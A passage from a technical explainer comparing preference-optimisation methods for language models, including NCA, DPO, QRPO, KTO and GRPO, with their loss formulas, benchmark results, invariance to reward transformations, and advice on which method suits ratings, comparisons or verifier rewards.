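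NCA also outperformed DPO in a second experiment, on reasoning problems with one chosen and one rejected solution each. For Mistral-7B, the average over eight benchmarks was 24.5% after SFT, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA. For the larger Mixtral-8×7B, DPO lowered the average from 56.3% to 50.1%, while NCA raised it to 57.9%. The solutions had no ratings, so NCA's advantage cannot have come from absolute rewards. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the absolute likelihood of the chosen solutions, which rose under NCA and fell under DPO. Adding an SFT term to DPO addresses the same problem, but they did not include that method in this comparison.

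### QRPO: a rank among reference answers

DPO trains on pairs of answers because comparing them cancels $Z(x)$, the sum over all possible answers in the formula for the optimal policy. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows how to compute $Z(x)$ exactly and so train on single answers.

Their first step is to write $Z$ as an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers from the reference model. Estimating that average directly is hopeless, because a few very high rewards dominate it. For normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, they calculate that it would take about $10^{40}$ samples. But $Z$ depends only on how the rewards are distributed, so they replace each reward with one whose distribution they know. The new reward is the answer's quantile $F$, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. If the original rewards vary continuously,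 quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right).$$

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) then fits each answer's log-ratio to its target with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \left(F(x,y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta \log Z$ is 0.77, so only answers in the top 23% become more likely. An answer at the 95th percentile should become about 6 times as likely, and one at the median should become about 0.07 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.01$, only the top 5% become more likely.

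Starting from an SFT model, Matrenok and colleagues trained Llama 8B on LeetCode programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. REBEL fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for length.

| Training | What it uses from the rewards | LeetCode, average pass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 20.9 |
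| Further SFT on correct programs | Correct or not | 18.8 |
| SimPO | Order of two programs | 22.3 |
| REBEL | Difference between two programs | 26.1 |
| DPO | Order of two programs | 30.2 |
| QRPO | Rank among the reference model's programs | 32.7 |

QRPO scored 2.5 points higher than DPO, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4. REBEL used the size of the reward differences but scored lower than DPO, so using more information about the reward does not guarantee a better result.

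On chat tasks, QRPO had the highest length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score with Llama on both datasets, for example 49.8% on UltraFeedback against 39.4% for DPO. With Mistral 7B, QRPO and DPO both scored 38.8% on UltraFeedback. Models trained with DPO and SimPO also learned to favour long answers, while those trained with QRPO and REBEL did not. The reward model in these experiments corrects for length, and Matrenok and colleagues suspect that reducing its scores to a winner and a loser discards this correction.

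### How absolute is a quantile?

QRPO uses the quantile of a reward, which is a rank, although Matrenok and colleagues describe the method as learning from absolute rewards. Every quantile stays the same if you add a constant to all the rewards, multiply them by 10, or change the gaps between them without reordering them.

| Method | Add 10 | Multiply by 10 | New gaps, same order | Equal rewards |
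|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, higher score wins each pair | No change | No change | No change | No pairs to train on |
| KTO, labels from a cut-off of 0.5 | All answers count as good | No change for rewards of 0 and 1 | Changes if a score crosses the cut-off | All count as good, or all as bad |
| InfoNCA and NCA | No change | Same as dividing $\alpha$ by 10 | Targets change | Target is the reference model |
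| QRPO | No change | No change | No change | Target is the reference model |

In some experiments the rank was very coarse. The programs estimated each quantile using 1 to 20 reference answers, and in the main chat experiments on one of the two datasets they used only one. The quantile then just compared two answers, and was 1 if the training answer scored at least as high as the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

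DPO compares two training answers with each other, so it must treat one as worse even if both are excellent. QRPO can make both more likely because it compares each with the reference model's answers. This comparison becomes less useful as the policy improves, because almost every new answer is then better than the reference model's. Matrenok and colleagues therefore recommend updating the reference model between rounds, and show that $N$ rounds with a given $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round with $\beta/N$ when the reward stays fixed.

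They also argue that fixed targets prevent probability from drifting to unwanted answers. Their results support this only for larger values of $\beta$. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, chosen answers became more likely and rejected ones less likely. At 0.01 and below, both became less likely, and their best chat results came from a $\beta$ of 0.0003. Those runs improved quickly but later deteriorated sharply.

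Quantiles work poorly with a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. In the maths example, correct answers have a quantile of 1, but wrong ones have 0.75, because three quarters of the reference answers score no higher. Matrenok and colleagues provide a version of QRPO for rewards with few possible values, which computes $Z$ from the quantiles. With this version and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal pass rate is 0.80, compared with more than 0.999 when the verifier's marks are used directly. QRPO would learn less from a success on a harder question. For a question with a pass rate of 0.01, the quantiles are 1 and 0.99, and the optimal pass rate is only 0.011.

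### Ratings, comparisons and verifiers

A relative method suits human comparisons, since the data contain no absolute level to preserve. IPO or a regularised reward model is safer than plain DPO when each pair has only one label. When the chosen answer is a correct solution, pairwise NCA or an SFT term helps keep its likelihood from falling. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and code, and DPO for tasks such as summarising, where the preferred answer is only the better of two.

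A rating contains more information than a comparison between answers, but how much of it is usable depends on the rater. If one consistent judge gave all the scores, the gaps between them are probably meaningful, and Dr. GRPO, InfoNCA or REBEL can use them. If the scale varies from prompt to prompt, ranks are more reliable, which favours QRPO. None of these methods uses the absolute level of the scores, so a developer who wants to discourage a whole set of bad answers needs a fixed cut-off to label each answer good or bad. KTO can train on those labels, and it also suits products that collect a thumbs up or down without asking users to compare answers.

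GRPO, MaxRL and NFT all work with a verifier's rewards of 0 and 1, and NFT and MaxRL rely on 0 meaning "wrong". Partial credit requires more thought because the methods handle it differently. GRPO treats a group of programs that each pass either all or half of their tests exactly like a group that each pass either all or none, while NFT makes a smaller update for the first group. TailRL is an option when the highest scores are rare and matter most. But if a program that passes nine tests out of ten is useless to the user, 0 is a more accurate reward than partial credit.
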